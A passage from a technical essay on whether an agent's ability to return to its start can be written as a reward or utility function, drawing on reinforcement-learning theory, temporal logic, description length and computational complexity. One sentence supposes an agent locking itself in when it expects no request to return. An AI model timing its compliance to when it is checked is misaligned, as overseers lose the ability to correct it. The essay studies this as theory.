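Skalse and Abate similarly find that, in tasks involving risk, a reward function can match an objective in one environment but not in all environments. A cautious person might prefer a sure reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists represent this caution by applying a function such as the square root to the total, which values the sure reward at 2.24 and the gamble at 1.66. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one route leads to each end state, a designer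 can choose rewards that add up to the square root of each original total. But the designer needs to know the environment in detail, and the same rewards would produce different behaviour elsewhere. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, no reward function can reproduce these square roots for every possible sequence of states and actions. The only order-preserving changes a reward function can make to the totals across all sequences are rescaling them and adding a constant.

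Defining utility over histories solves the problem for risk but not for option value. The square root of the total reward is a function of the history, so one utility function over histories can express the cautious preference in every map. Option value depends on whether the agent can get back, which the history S, A, L doesn't determine.

### The same limit in temporal logic

Computer scientists came across a similar limit when they wrote specifications for programs. In computation tree logic, the requirement that the start always stays reachable is

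AG EF start.

A means "on every path", G "at every point", E "on some path", and F "now or later". The formula AG EF start therefore means that from every point on every path, some path leads to the start. A linear-time formula can use G and F but not A or E. It describes one path at a time, and it is true of a system if it is true of all the system's paths.

No linear-time formula is equivalent to AG EF start. Finkbeiner (2011), in *Automata, Games and Verification*, gives a short proof that works by removing paths. It is easy to follow in the two-lamp world without the pit:

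1. Leave the door at L unlocked. The agent can get back to S from everywhere, so AG EF start is true.
2. Suppose that some linear-time formula φ is equivalent to it. Then φ is true of every path.
3. Lock the door at L. On the remaining paths, the agent either walks between S and A forever or goes to L at some point and stays there. All of these paths existed before, because the agent was always free to stay at L. So φ is still true of every path.
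4. The agent can now get stuck at L, so AG EF start is false. The two formulas are not equivalent after all.

Kfoury's *Model-Checking* (2018) states the general fact behind the proof: removing paths from a system never makes a true linear-time formula false. Removing paths can, however, falsify a true statement about what is possible.

Finkbeiner also proves that if a formula with A and E has any linear-time equivalent, deleting every A and E from it produces one, so there is only one candidate to check. Deleting them from AG EF start leaves GF start, which requires the agent to return to the start infinitely often. This is a reach objective, and an agent that settles at L with the door open doesn't meet it.

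The proof of this second result uses systems with only one path, where "on some path" and "on every path" mean the same thing. A designer could accidentally create such a system by removing every move that a policy doesn't make from map 1, and only then checking whether the agent can return. An agent that stays at L would count as trapped because the reduced map doesn't contain the route it could have taken, so the check has to use the full map.

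The proof is older than these lecture notes. *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited* (Emerson and Halpern, 1986) uses it to show that linear-time logic can't express even the simpler EF start. Leslie Lamport published a similar result in 1980, but his proof relied on systems whose possible next steps could depend on how they had reached their current state. Emerson and Halpern prove their result for systems with a fixed set of transitions, which is closer to how programs work.

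Lamport preferred linear-time logic for reasoning about concurrent programs, in which several processes run at once. Emerson and Halpern disagree, though they accept that it is generally adequate for checking existing programs, because people then usually want to know what holds on every path. But if a program is supposed to have real choices, its specification has to require that the alternatives exist, and this takes branching-time logic. An option-value objective similarly requires that an agent have alternatives available.

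A logical formula is true or false of a whole system, whereas a utility function ranks policies within one, so the result from logic doesn't by itself prove anything about utility functions. But both proofs depend on a path that looks the same whether or not there is a way back.

### Signs and larger states

One objection is that the two-lamp world is unfair because the agent can't see which map it is in. If a sign at S identified the map, the histories in the two maps would differ, and a utility function could give 1 to going to L after a sign for map 1 and 0 to going to L after a sign for map 2. This function would match the original objective in both maps, but not in a third map where the sign is for map 1 and the door at L locks anyway. The sign is part of the state, but its accuracy is a fact about the map, so the function agrees with the original objective only in maps where the sign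 is accurate. That may be enough for a designer who controls the signs.

Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to see more than the agent does, and to base the goal on what the designer sees. A designer who can look at the lock could score S, A, L differently in the two maps. But to infer from the bolt's position whether the agent can leave, the designer must know how bolts and doors work, and that knowledge is also part of the map.

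Another reply is to extend the state, usually by adding memory. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis (2019) treats all histories that end in the same state and lead to the same preferences about what to do next as one new state. Preferences then depend only on the new state. But in the two-lamp world the agent remembers S, A, L in both maps, so memory of the route doesn't distinguish them.

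Pitis also points out that when an agent is judged by its history alone, it is unclear whether to judge what happened or what could have happened. If an agent risked entering a dangerous region but got past it, an evaluator has to assume something about what the agent would have done inside. Pitis therefore defines preferences over pairs of a starting state and a policy. Such a pair covers everything that might happen by chance under the policy, but not routes that the policy never takes. An agent that stays at L in map 1 never uses the way back, so the pair leaves out the route that makes L valuable.

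Adding the map to the state separates the two cases. But the extended world has its own map, which could also be different. Suppose the agent is in the state "P in map 1" and finds a ladder there. The table gives 0, because the pit in map 1 has no exit, but the original objective gives 1. A fixed table over extended states is therefore right only if the labels are accurate, just as the earlier utility function needed an accurate sign.

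A function that takes the actual map as an argument does not have this problem, and it is robustly equivalent to the original objective. It is not a counterexample to Theorem 3, because it is itself a modal reward and the theorem covers only rewards that do not take the map as an argument.

Skalse and Abate also suggest a version that doesn't need the whole map as an argument. They add a side task that pays 1 each time the agent enters the start state, with a discount factor very close to 1. If V(s′) is the optimal value of this side task from the next state s′, the agent's reward is

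R(s, a, s′) · tanh(V(s′)),

where R is the reward for the main task. The function tanh turns 0 into 0 and large values into numbers just below 1, so the agent gets nothing for moving to a state from which it can't return. In the two-lamp world with a discount factor of 0.99, V is about 50 at L in map 1 and at P in map 2, and 0 at the other lamp in each map. If the main task pays 1 for ending at a lamp, the formula reproduces all six original scores almost exactly. It still depends on the map, but only through V.

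Robust equivalence has a limit of its own, which matters when the agent doesn't know the map. Suppose a designer multiplies all the original scores by ten in map 1 and leaves them alone in map 2. The new objective ranks all policies as before under each map, so it is robustly equivalent to the original. Now suppose the agent thinks map 1 has a probability of 0.3 and can't find out more before it has to choose:

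| Choice | Expected score, original | Expected score, new objective |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| P | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 |

The original objective favours P and the new one favours L. Even if two objectives agree on the ranking in each map, that doesn't determine how much weight one map should get relative to the other. A translation that gives the same numbers as the original, like the map-dependent formula for the two-lamp world, avoids this problem.

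### Turning the possibility into an event

The later test is the best reply for a designer who wants to keep the map out of the utility function. It replaces "the agent can return" with "the agent returns when somebody asks". Linear-time logic can express this as G(asked → F start), which means that every request is eventually followed by a visit to the start. Kfoury gives a formula of this form as an example of a property that both kinds of logic can express.

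The formula is false whenever the agent receives a request and stays at L forever, even if the door is open. To distinguish an agent that refuses from one that is trapped, the history has to include the attempt to leave. Locking the door then replaces a history in which the agent pushes and gets out with one in which it pushes and stays, and a utility function can score the two differently. In the proof from logic, locking the door only removes a history.

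If every agent does its best once the request comes, and the test is long enough, the test ranks all ways of spending the first two steps as the original objective does in every deterministic map. But it doesn't rank complete policies the same way, because a policy that goes to L in map 1 and then ignores the request gets no credit for the open door.

When outcomes are random, even the best policies can differ between the two objectives. If the door at L in map 2 opens with probability 0.5 and otherwise jams permanently, L and P tie under the original objective, but P does better under the test.

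The timing of the request also matters. The two-lamp objective depends only on where the agent is after step two, so one request at that moment is enough. An agent that should always be able to return would have to expect a request at any time. Otherwise it could lock itself in when it knew no request was coming, as long as it got out before the next one.

The table compares each translation with the original objective. It assumes that the map-dependent utility receives the true map, that the policy-copying utility rewards every optimal action, not just one, and that the later test is long enough and runs in a deterministic world.

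| Translation | Best policies, one map | All policies, one map | Best policies, every map | All policies, every map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed table | Same | Same | Differ in some maps | Differ in some maps |
| Map-dependent | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Later test | Same until the request | Same if the agent then does its best | Same until the request | Same if the agent then does its best |
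| Policy-copying | Same | Can differ | Differ in some maps | Differ in some maps |

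## How long the translated objective is to describe

Every policy has a policy-copying utility, even that of a robot that only twitches. Shah concludes that we can't predict anything about an agent just from knowing that it maximizes some utility over histories. In Fernandez's summary, not all behaviour is goal-directed, so an agent can maximize a utility function without being goal-directed in the ordinary sense.

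Shah was answering people who worry about advanced AI. AI Impacts' outline of their case includes the premises that anyone who cares about anything does best by assigning it consistent numerical values and maximizing the expected sum, and that highly intelligent goal-directed agents are dangerous. Shah thinks people probably will build goal-directed agents, but that this conclusion follows from facts about people, not from a theorem about utility.

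Requiring preferences to be coherent shortens their description somewhat. Suppose an agent has a strict preference between any two of ten outcomes. Recording its choice from each of the 45 pairs takes 45 bits. If its preferences are also transitive, a ranking is enough, and specifying one of the 10! = 3,628,800 possible rankings takes about 22 bits. Once the agent also chooses between lotteries, there are infinitely many pairs, but under von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions ten numbers are enough to determine every choice. However, the conditions give no reason to prefer one set of ten numbers to another. If the outcomes are whole histories, each history has its own number, so four possible actions at each of twenty steps give over a trillion numbers.

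### Simple goals and simple policies

The usual reply to Shah is to accept only simple utility functions. "Simple" can be defined precisely by description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that computes the function in a fixed programming language.

Fernandez proposes that a system's behaviour is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by modelling the system as an expected-utility maximizer. One program could predict the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world and pick whatever behaviour best brings about the exact consequences of the twitching. The second program is longer and predicts no better, so the robot isn't goal-directed. Treating a system as goal-directed can also save time. For example, looking for a winning move is usually a better way to guess a chess program's next move than working through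 its source code by hand.

Describing an agent by its goal can take far fewer bits than listing its actions. Suppose an agent always takes a shortest route to one particular cell of a 20 by 20 maze. Listing its action in every cell takes 2 bits per cell, or 800 bits. Naming its goal takes about 9 bits, because the goal is one of 400 cells. Someone who already has the maze and a route-finding program can use the goal in place of the list. If the agent heads for the same cell in each of ten new mazes, the lists take 8,000 bits in total, but naming the goal still takes only about 9 bits.

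Other behaviour is easier to describe as a policy. "Never lie" is a short rule about actions, but a utility function over states of the world would have to pick out the states that honest people bring about, and those could be any states. Describing people seems to require both policies and utilities. Habits and norms predict much of what people do on an ordinary day, while simple goals and beliefs probably predict better when someone faces an unusual situation and has time to think.

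Shah objects that if the best available model determines whether something is goal-directed, many people should regard their laptops as goal-directed, since they have no better way to predict them. Fernandez's shortest-program criterion avoids this because the shortest program doesn't depend on what the observer knows, though it does depend on the programming language. A defender can also accept that some harmless things, such as mice, are goal-directed.

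### Action logs

Another reply to Shah is to allow only utilities over states. A state normally contains no record of what the agent did, so a utility over states can't reward the agent for copying a policy. But if the designer defines each state to include a log of all the agent's actions so far, a utility over states can do whatever a utility over histories can.

The log also affects measures of option value. In map 1 of the two-lamp world, suppose the agent in the pit has two buttons that do nothing. The log records which one it presses, so it can reach two states after one step, four after two, and eight after three. The number of states grows the same way from L, where the agent's two actions have different effects. If every logged state has its own independent random reward, P and L have the same POWER. With the four goals used earlier, which ignore the log, P still has a POWER of 0.25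 and L 0.70.

Turner, who developed the measure with colleagues, discussed such a log with a critic who thought it should make no difference, since the log is a tiny addition to the world and the pit is as much of a trap as before. The critic suggested weighting goals with a simplicity prior, which gives a goal of description length k a weight proportional to 2⁻ᵏ. Turner agreed that POWER is equal everywhere when logged states have independent rewards, and thought the goals people care about are much more structured than that. But Turner doubted that a simplicity prior would remove goals that depend on the log, since a reward of 1 for a log that begins with a chosen sequence of actions is easy to write down.

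If an agent presses one of two buttons ten times, there are 1,024 possible logs of its presses. Specifying an arbitrary division of these logs into good and bad takes 1,024 bits, so a simplicity prior gives almost every such goal negligible weight. But the prior still favors a few goals that are very short to describe. A goal that rewards one particular log takes 10 bits, and a goal that rewards every log beginning with the left button takes only 1.

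Turner also pointed out that the log has to keep recording after the agent has lost all influence over everything else. An ordinary security camera is different, because once somebody destroys the robot, its choices no longer affect what the camera films.

### Bounds for the four translations

Write K(x) for the description length of x, and let c be the length of a program that computes the utility when someone supplies the map. For the fixed table,

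K(table) ≤ K(map) + c + a small constant.

The proof constructs a program that contains the map and the rule, applies the rule to every state and prints the results. The constant accounts for the length of the instructions that join these parts.

The table can be much shorter than this. In the two-lamp world, picking one of the 65,536 deterministic maps takes 16 bits, but the table needs only 2 bits, one for whether the agent can return from P and one for whether it can return from L.

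The bound holds in only one direction. The table doesn't determine the map, since 3,696 of the 65,536 maps produce the same table as map 1. It doesn't determine the rule either. A designer could give 1 to a lamp two steps from the start and 0 to a lamp one step away. In map 1, this produces L = 1 and P = 0, as the original objective does. In map 2, it produces the same values, but they no longer match the original objective.

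A map-dependent translation has length c however large the world is. The two-lamp version has 4 × 65,536 = 262,144 entries when written out over extended states, but a program of about c bits prints them all. If somebody also has to send the agent the map, the total is c + K(map), which is the fixed table's upper bound. The map-dependent version therefore has no advantage in length in a single environment. It saves bits when the agent needs a map anyway to plan, or when one rule has to work in many environments.

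The later test also has a fixed length, and it may well be the shortest of the four. Its program only has to check whether the agent visited S after the request, so it doesn't need to search for routes. The program gets longer if the designer wants particular future goals. Stating that every cell is equally likely takes a few words, while listing ten arbitrary goals from a grid of 400 cells takes about 64 bits. Kreps's representation can need as many tastes as there are options, but a short loop can generate them if each taste assigns value to only one option.

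For policy-copying, the bound runs both ways. A program that computes the policy needs only a few more instructions to check whether an action matches it. In the other direction, a program that has the utility function can try each action and take the one that scores 1. So

K(copying utility) = K(policy), give or take a small constant.

An arbitrary policy over histories would be too long to write down. With four actions, there are more possible action sequences by step 133 than atoms in the observable universe (usually estimated at 10⁸⁰), so nobody could build an agent that looked up an arbitrary answer for each. Any agent that somebody does build has a program of manageable length, and the utility function that copies it is only slightly longer.

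This causes trouble for the simplicity reply. A short policy always has a short utility function, so the twitching robot passes the test. One could demand instead that the utility function be much shorter than the policy. But if a policy is the best one for some utility function in some map, then

K(policy) ≤ K(utility) + K(map) + p,

where p is the length of a program that finds best policies and breaks ties. A goal and a map together can therefore never be shorter than the policy by more than p. In the maze, the 800-bit list of actions was not the shortest description of the policy. "Take a shortest route to this cell" also describes it, and is about as long as the goal once the maze is known.

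Comparing lengths alone is therefore not enough to tell a goal-directed agent from any other. Fernandez's criterion partly avoids this problem because it depends on what the shortest program does, not how long it is. Counting running time as well as length also helps, since a short program that finds the best chess move by trying every game would never finish in practice.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), by Armstrong and Mindermann, considers an observer who knows a person's policy and wants to infer their reward function. Because people make mistakes, the observer must also infer a planner, the procedure that turns rewards into actions. Any reward function fits the policy if the observer can choose the planner freely. Preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out wrong answers, because two of the simplest pairs are a perfect planner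 with a reward for copying the policy, and a planner that follows the policy regardless of reward, with a reward of zero everywhere.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the pair people would consider reasonable is longer, because it has to specify the person's biases as well as their behaviour, and there is no obvious short way to calculate the biases from the behaviour. An observer who acts on a wrong pair could cause almost the worst possible outcome by the person's real preferences. Critics have asked whether this argument would count against Occam's razor in general. For option value, the argument means that someone who watches an agent avoid the pit in map 1 can't conclude from length alone that the agent values being able to return.

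### Traps in a grid

Skalse and Abate think it impractical to list every state from which an agent can return. For example, a 20-by-20 grid might have some cells that are traps with no exit, while every other cell has a chute back to the start. The agent can return from exactly the cells that are not traps, so the list is a fixed table of 400 yes-or-no entries.

If the traps are an arbitrary set of cells, describing them takes 399 bits, one for each of the 400 cells except the start, which can't be a trap. Fewer than one such set in a thousand has a description that saves more than 10 bits, because there are 2³⁹⁹ sets but fewer than 2³⁸⁹ programs shorter than 389 bits.

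If the traps fill a rectangle, two opposite corners are enough to specify them. Each corner is one of 400 cells, which takes 8.6 bits, so the two take about 17. This is slightly more than necessary, because different pairs of corners can give the same rectangle. The grid contains 44,100 rectangles, so picking one requires only about 15.4 bits.

The figures below leave out the fixed instructions that turn the bits into a set of cells.

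| Trap cells | 20 by 20 grid | 2,000 by 2,000 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary set | 400 bits | 4,000,000 bits |
| Five scattered cells | 36 bits | 103 bits |
| Rectangle, by two corners | 17 bits | 44 bits |
| Random-number generator with a 32-bit seed | 32 bits | 32 bits |

Writing out the table for the larger grid by hand would take four million entries. If the traps form a rectangle, though, the table's shortest description is only 27 bits longer than for the smaller grid. The effort of writing out a table is therefore a poor guide to its description length. Skalse and Abate are right that a person couldn't enumerate the states of a complicated environment, but the utility function such an enumeration would produce may still be simple.

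Their objection still holds as a point about knowledge. A designer can write down two corners only after finding out where the traps are. A short description can also be hard to find. Traps placed by a random-number generator look arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know the seed, and no general procedure can find the shortest program for every table. Finding a 17-bit description shows only that the shortest one is no longer than that.

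Without the chutes, the table can be much simpler than the map. If the start is in a corner and both of its neighbours are traps, the agent can't get back to it from any other cell, because it would have to pass through one of them. The table can then be described as "only the start", whatever the other 397 cells contain. An arbitrary arrangement of those cells would add 397 bits to the map's description and nothing to the table's.

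### The choice of programming language

All these lengths depend on the language. Putting an interpreter in front of a program written in one language lets it run in another. If the interpreters between two languages take a and b bits, an objective's description length differs between the languages by at most the larger of a and b. The difference in length between two objectives can change by up to a + b, because one objective might get longer while the other gets shorter.

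How much the choice of language matters depends on how much it changes the length of the rule. Suppose that in a general-purpose language, the rule "can the agent get back to the start?" takes 100 characters of 8 bits each, or 800 bits, mostly for the search through possible routes. In a language with a built-in command for reachability, like EF in computation tree logic, it might take 5 characters, or 40 bits. With arbitrary traps, the rule is shorter than the table in square grids with sides of at least 29 cells in the first language and at least 7 in the second. The choice between these languages therefore affects which description is shorter only in grids with sides of 7 to 28 cells.

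When the traps form a rectangle, the rule is shorter than the two corners only if the grid's sides are longer than 1,024 cells in the language with the built-in command, or 2²⁰⁰ cells in the general-purpose language. With several environments, the rule can be shorter even on small grids. If each 20 by 20 grid has its own rectangle, the rule is shorter than the combined tables from the third grid onward in the language with the built-in command, and from the 47th in the general-purpose language. These comparisons assume that the agent already has the map, so its description doesn't count toward either length.

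Someone could rig a language by giving one arbitrary subset of the 400 cells its own one-letter command. The table for that subset would then have a very short description, but the interpreter would have to contain the 400 bits instead. The trick also can't work for many subsets at once, because there are 2⁴⁰⁰ of them and no language has more than 1,023 descriptions shorter than 10 bits.

Fernandez accepts that people who use different languages will disagree about how goal-directed a system is, but only by a constant. That constant matters little when the system's behaviour takes a very long description. In the two-lamp world, however, the table takes 2 bits and any interpreter would take far more, so every comparison of lengths depends on the language.

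A constant can also have a large effect on a simplicity prior. Each additional bit halves a goal's weight, so changing the gap between two goals' lengths by 10 bits changes their relative weight by a factor of 1,024. Switching from the general-purpose language to the one with a built-in command would multiply the return rule's weight by 2⁷⁶⁰ relative to a table whose length stayed the same.

If the agent sees the world through a camera, every translation must also include a program that recognizes the start and the lamps, which might take millions of bits. When two translations use the same recognition program, it doesn't affect the difference between their lengths. The difference between a 17-bit table and an 800-bit rule would then be a tiny share of the total length, but a simplicity prior would still make the table 2⁷⁸³ times as probable as the rule.

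## How hard the translated objective is to compute

The 800-bit rule for whether an agent can get back to the start may never finish running in practice on a large map, like the short chess program that tries every game. Some definitions of simplicity add the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the program's length, but this penalty is small. A search through 2¹⁰⁰ states adds only about 100 bits, although it would take 40 trillion years at a billion states per second.

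A neural network is also limited by its depth. Its layers run one after another, so a network with ten layers performs only ten steps in sequence, however wide the layers are. It can't compute a function that needs more sequential steps than that, even if a short program could.

### Listed maps and compact maps

Reachability is easy to compute from a full list of states and links, because a search backward from S needs to look at each link only once. In a corridor of 1,000 rooms, this search takes 999 rounds. A method with fewer rounds suits a network better. It records which rooms are one step apart, joins pairs of these routes to cover two steps, then joins the results to cover four, and so on. Ten rounds cover routes of up to 1,024 steps, but each round considers up to a billion combinations of start, midpoint and end.

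Large environments are seldom specified by listing every transition. Suppose a world has 30 switches, each on or off, and the agent can try to flip one per step. There are 2³⁰ states, or about 1.07 billion, and about 32 billion state-action pairs. Listing the next state for every pair would take about 120 gigabytes, but the rules that determine when a switch moves might fit in a few lines.

Galperin and Wigderson studied graphs with compact descriptions of this kind in *Succinct representations of graphs* (1983). They found no nontrivial graph problem that could still be solved in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the description's length. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis generalized their results. According to *The complexity gap in the static analysis of cache accesses* (2022), reachability becomes PSPACE-complete when the graph has a compact description. PSPACE is the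 class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class, because every other problem in the class can be converted into it in polynomial time.

The proof in *Probabilistically Checkable Reconfiguration Proofs and Inapproximability of Reconfiguration Problems* (2024) uses a world where a single rule gives each state's successor, and the problem is to decide whether the all-zeros state is connected to the all-ones state. A state can represent the contents of a computer's memory, and applying the rule can represent one tick of its clock. Whether the chain of states reaches the target then depends on whether the computer accepts its input. The agent has no choices in such a world, yet predicting where it will end up is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. If the target state also leads to S, and no other route does,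 the same proof applies to whether the agent can return to the start.

These results are about the worst case, and nobody has proved that PSPACE-complete problems need more than polynomial time, although most computer scientists expect that they do. A full search is still manageable with thirty switches. At ten million links per second, it takes a little under an hour, and marking the visited states takes 134 megabytes, at one bit per state. A program can use far less memory by storing only the midpoint of a possible route, then the midpoint of each half in turn, and so on. The midpoints take about 900 bits, but the search can need up to 2⁹³⁰ checks.

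Some compact worlds need no search. If the agent can undo every action, it can always return to its starting state, no matter how many switches there are. A designer who can prove that every action is reversible therefore knows that the agent can return from any of the 1.07 billion states.

### Who does the search

The translations put the work in different places:

| Translation | Work before the agent acts | Work at each evaluation | Work left to the agent |
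|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed table | One full search | One lookup | Finding a high-scoring state |
| Map-dependent | None | Up to one full search | Finding a high-scoring state |
| Later test | None | Checking whether the agent is at S | Finding the way back, and judging beforehand whether there is one |
| Policy-copying | Finding the best policy | Running the policy once | Choosing the action that scores 1 |

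With 30 switches, a fixed table takes an hour of searching to build and 134 megabytes to store. If training then needs a million evaluations, each is a quick lookup. A map-dependent utility that searched the whole map for each evaluation would need about a century for the same training. It could store its answers, but if the map never changed, this would turn it into a fixed table. If the agent's model of the world changes after every step, the stored answers might be wrong, and the program has to search again or use an approximation.

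The later test requires no search, but an agent that plans ahead still has to predict whether it will get back, so the hard calculation moves from the utility function to the agent. An agent that learns by trial and error can avoid this calculation, but only by sometimes getting trapped.

The test can take a very long time. Suppose the agent can always flip switch 1, but can flip any other switch only when the switch just before it is on and all switches before that one are off. With two switches, it takes three flips (switch 1, switch 2, switch 1) to get from "only switch 2 on" to "all off". With 30 switches, getting from "only switch 30 on" to "all off" takes 1,073,741,823 flips, or 34 years at one flip per second. Every flip can be undone, and a program can use this fact to determine immediately that the agent can return, while a later test would take 34 years to confirm it.

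The route is easy to describe, however long it is. Call the instruction "flip switch 1" M₁, and let each further instruction be

Mₖ = Mₖ₋₁, flip switch k, Mₖ₋₁.

Thirty such lines specify all 1.07 billion flips. Planning researchers call instructions like these macros, and *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations* discusses work by Giménez and Jonsson on planning problems whose solutions can be exponentially long. An agent could therefore easily store a plan for getting back but not have enough time to carry it out.

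The time and memory that policy-copying requires depend on how the designer stores the policy. A list of actions is quick to use but needs an entry for every state. The instruction "search for the best route and take its first step" is short, but each evaluation requires a search.

### Memory for histories

Computing a utility over histories may take a lot of memory even when its rule is simple. Suppose an agent gets a reward whenever it was in a certain room exactly k steps ago. Its present state doesn't show this, so the extended state must use one bit for each of the previous k steps to record whether the agent was in the room. A deterministic memory therefore needs 2ᵏ states, or 1,024 for k = 10.

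No smaller memory works if the agent can enter or leave the room at every step. Any two different records differ at some step. If both left the memory in the same state, it would produce the same answer for both when that step was exactly k steps in the past, and that answer would be wrong for one of them.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes reward machines, which are memories of this kind with a reward rule attached to each memory state. It also describes the usual way to train an agent on a temporal-logic formula. A program converts the formula into an automaton, a finite memory that reads the history one step at a time, and combines the automaton's states with those of the environment. The program then attaches rewards to this combined world, and an ordinary learning algorithm trains the agent in it. For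 a grid of 400 cells and the ten-step record, the combined world has up to 409,600 states.

In the worst case, a formula of length n needs an automaton with exponentially many states in n, even if the automaton can guess. Removing the guesses can add another exponential, so a deterministic automaton may need about 2 to the power 2ⁿ states, ignoring constants in the exponents. In the room example, an automaton that can guess which visit will matter needs only about k states, because it can count from that visit.

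A passcode example shows where the second exponential comes from. A screen displays a series of codes with k binary digits each, then a final code, which must match an earlier one. A formula whose length grows with k² can state this requirement. A deterministic memory has to record which of the 2ᵏ codes have appeared so far, and there are 2 to the power 2ᵏ possible sets of codes. For k = 10, that number has 309 digits.

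The later test usually avoids this growth, since one bit is enough to record whether a request is still open. But if the goal can be any of the 2³⁰ switch settings, recording it takes another 30 bits, and the number of extended states rises to about 10¹⁸. A program can easily store 30 bits, so the growth matters mainly for algorithms that learn a separate number for every extended state.

### Simple rewards with complex values

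Option value is a kind of value function, as Skalse and Abate's side task illustrates. For example, the highest probability of returning to S is the optimal undiscounted value of a task that gives a reward of 1 when the agent first reaches S.

Several theorems compare the complexity of rewards, maps, policies and values. Some concern the Q-function, the value of taking a given action now and acting optimally afterward. These apply to option value only if the difficulty they describe comes from working out what the agent can reach.

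*On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Luo and Ma, 2019) describes a world whose state is a number from 0 up to 1. One action doubles the number and drops any whole part. The other does the same but also adds 2⁻ᴴ, where H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever its state is at least one half, and loses a small amount of reward whenever it takes the action that adds. In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and the reward depends on the first digit after the point. The agent should therefore turn zeros into ones when they are H places away from that position.

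The map has at most three straight pieces for each action, but the best policy has 2ᴴ⁺¹ pieces, which is 2,048 when γ = 0.9. Dong and colleagues prove that any piecewise linear policy that earns at least 92 percent of the optimum needs a number of pieces exponential in H, so no network with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can come that close as H grows. The theorem assumes deterministic transitions and a starting state drawn uniformly at random. An agent that uses the map to look k steps ahead can act optimally with a Q-function of only 2ᴴ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ pieces.

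This result doesn't carry over to the ability to reach a target. By choosing when to add, the agent can get within 2⁻ᴴ of any number in H steps. It can therefore get that close to the target from every state, so the function that measures this ability is constant, and no function is simpler than that. In this world, it is collecting many rewards along the way that is difficult.

*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) describes a world that does carry over. The world has n switches, and the agent flips two at each step and gets a reward when all are off. Flipping two switches never changes whether the number that are on is odd or even, so the agent can reach "all off" from exactly those states where that number is even.

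Zhu and colleagues measure complexity with circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates, where a gate can have any number of inputs. A circuit of polynomial size and constant depth can compute the map and the reward. No such circuit can compute the optimal value, because it could then also determine whether the number of 1s in an input is odd or even, and computer scientists proved in the 1980s that circuits of this kind can't do that. Zhu and colleagues' result doesn't depend on any unproven assumption. If "all off" is the starting state, the result applies directly to the ability to return to the start.

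The theorem rules out only shallow circuits that can't count, so its practical consequences are modest. A program can count 30 switches in an instant, and so can a neural network with a single hidden layer of about 30 units, because its units can add up their inputs.

In the same world, some measures of option value are easier to compute than others. With 30 switches, the agent can reach exactly 536,870,912 states from any starting state, because the number of switches that are on must keep the same parity. The number of reachable states is therefore constant, although whether the agent can return to a particular state depends on where it is now. Empowerment and POWER with independent rewards are also constant, since the world looks the same from every state.

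Zhu and colleagues' main theorem covers a broader family, in which a counter points to one switch after another and the agent either flips the current switch or advances the counter. The agent is rewarded when the counter has finished and the switches match a target pattern. The map and reward again have shallow circuits, but the optimal Q-function doesn't. When flips always work and the counter starts at zero, the agent can always reach the target. The number of wrong switches determines how soon it gets there, and counting them is the hard part. The theorem therefore applies to discounted reachability, which depends on the number of steps, but not to the yes-or-no test of whether the target can be reached.

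Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, object that this gap is too small to matter for deep learning, because a network with a fixed number of layers can represent everything in the counter world, including the values. They use a logic puzzle called 3-SAT to construct a world with a larger gap. The state contains a list of n conditions, each of the form "switch 2 is on, or switch 5 is off, or switch 9 is on". The agent can either give up at once for a reward of 0.5 or set the n switches one at a time, which earns 1 if all the conditions hold at the end and 0 otherwise.

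The agent should continue exactly when some setting satisfies all the conditions. Checking one setting is easy, but with 30 switches there are again 1.07 billion settings. Feng and Zhong prove that the map and the reward have shallow circuits of polynomial size, but that computing the first step's optimal action or Q-function is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem whose proposed solutions are quick to check. They also prove that no network with a fixed number of layers, polynomial width and limited numerical precision can represent the optimal policy or value. This result assumes that such networks can't solve NP-complete problems, which is widely believed but unproven.

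This result applies to option value almost unchanged if we add a door at the end that leads back to S only when all the conditions hold. The agent can then return exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so computing a map-dependent utility requires solving the puzzle, while a later test only requires checking whether the agent came through the door. A policy-copying utility is no easier to compute here, because even the first correct action depends on the answer.

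In another of Feng and Zhong's worlds, the best policy is simple but its value is hard to compute. The agent works out the gates of a logic circuit one at a time and gets a reward if the output is 1. A good policy is to work out any gate whose inputs are already known. Predicting the output is P-complete, which means a program can do it in polynomial time, but running steps in parallel probably can't make it much faster. A network with a fixed number of layers can represent the policy but not the Q-function, on the unproven assumption that such networks can't solve every problem in P.

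If an output of 1 opens the door to S, an agent with this simple policy gets back to S whenever possible. Neither the agent nor its designer needs to know in advance whether it will succeed. The policy is enough to do well once a later test has begun, but not to decide beforehand whether to enter the circuit world.

Both 2023 papers also report experiments with simulated robots. Zhu and colleagues trained networks of the same size to predict the map, the reward and the Q-function in five environments, and the Q-function always had the largest error. Feng and Zhong found the same in four environments, where the policy's error was smaller than the Q-function's but larger than the other two. These Q-functions are for ordinary robot-control tasks, so the experiments are only weak evidence about the ability to return. Dong and colleagues found no realistic environment where a sufficiently large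 network couldn't represent the optimal Q-function.

The reward can also be easy to compute when the environment is hard to predict. Dong and colleagues point out that part of the state may follow very complicated rules that have no effect on the reward. For example, the weather outside a building might be too complicated for any network of reasonable size to predict, but if every door inside always opens from both sides, the agent can return to the start from every room.

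## Learning a reachability objective from samples

An agent that learns by trial and error has to take actions to find out what they do, including which doors open from both sides. It may need too many samples to learn this, even when the utility function is short and easy to compute.

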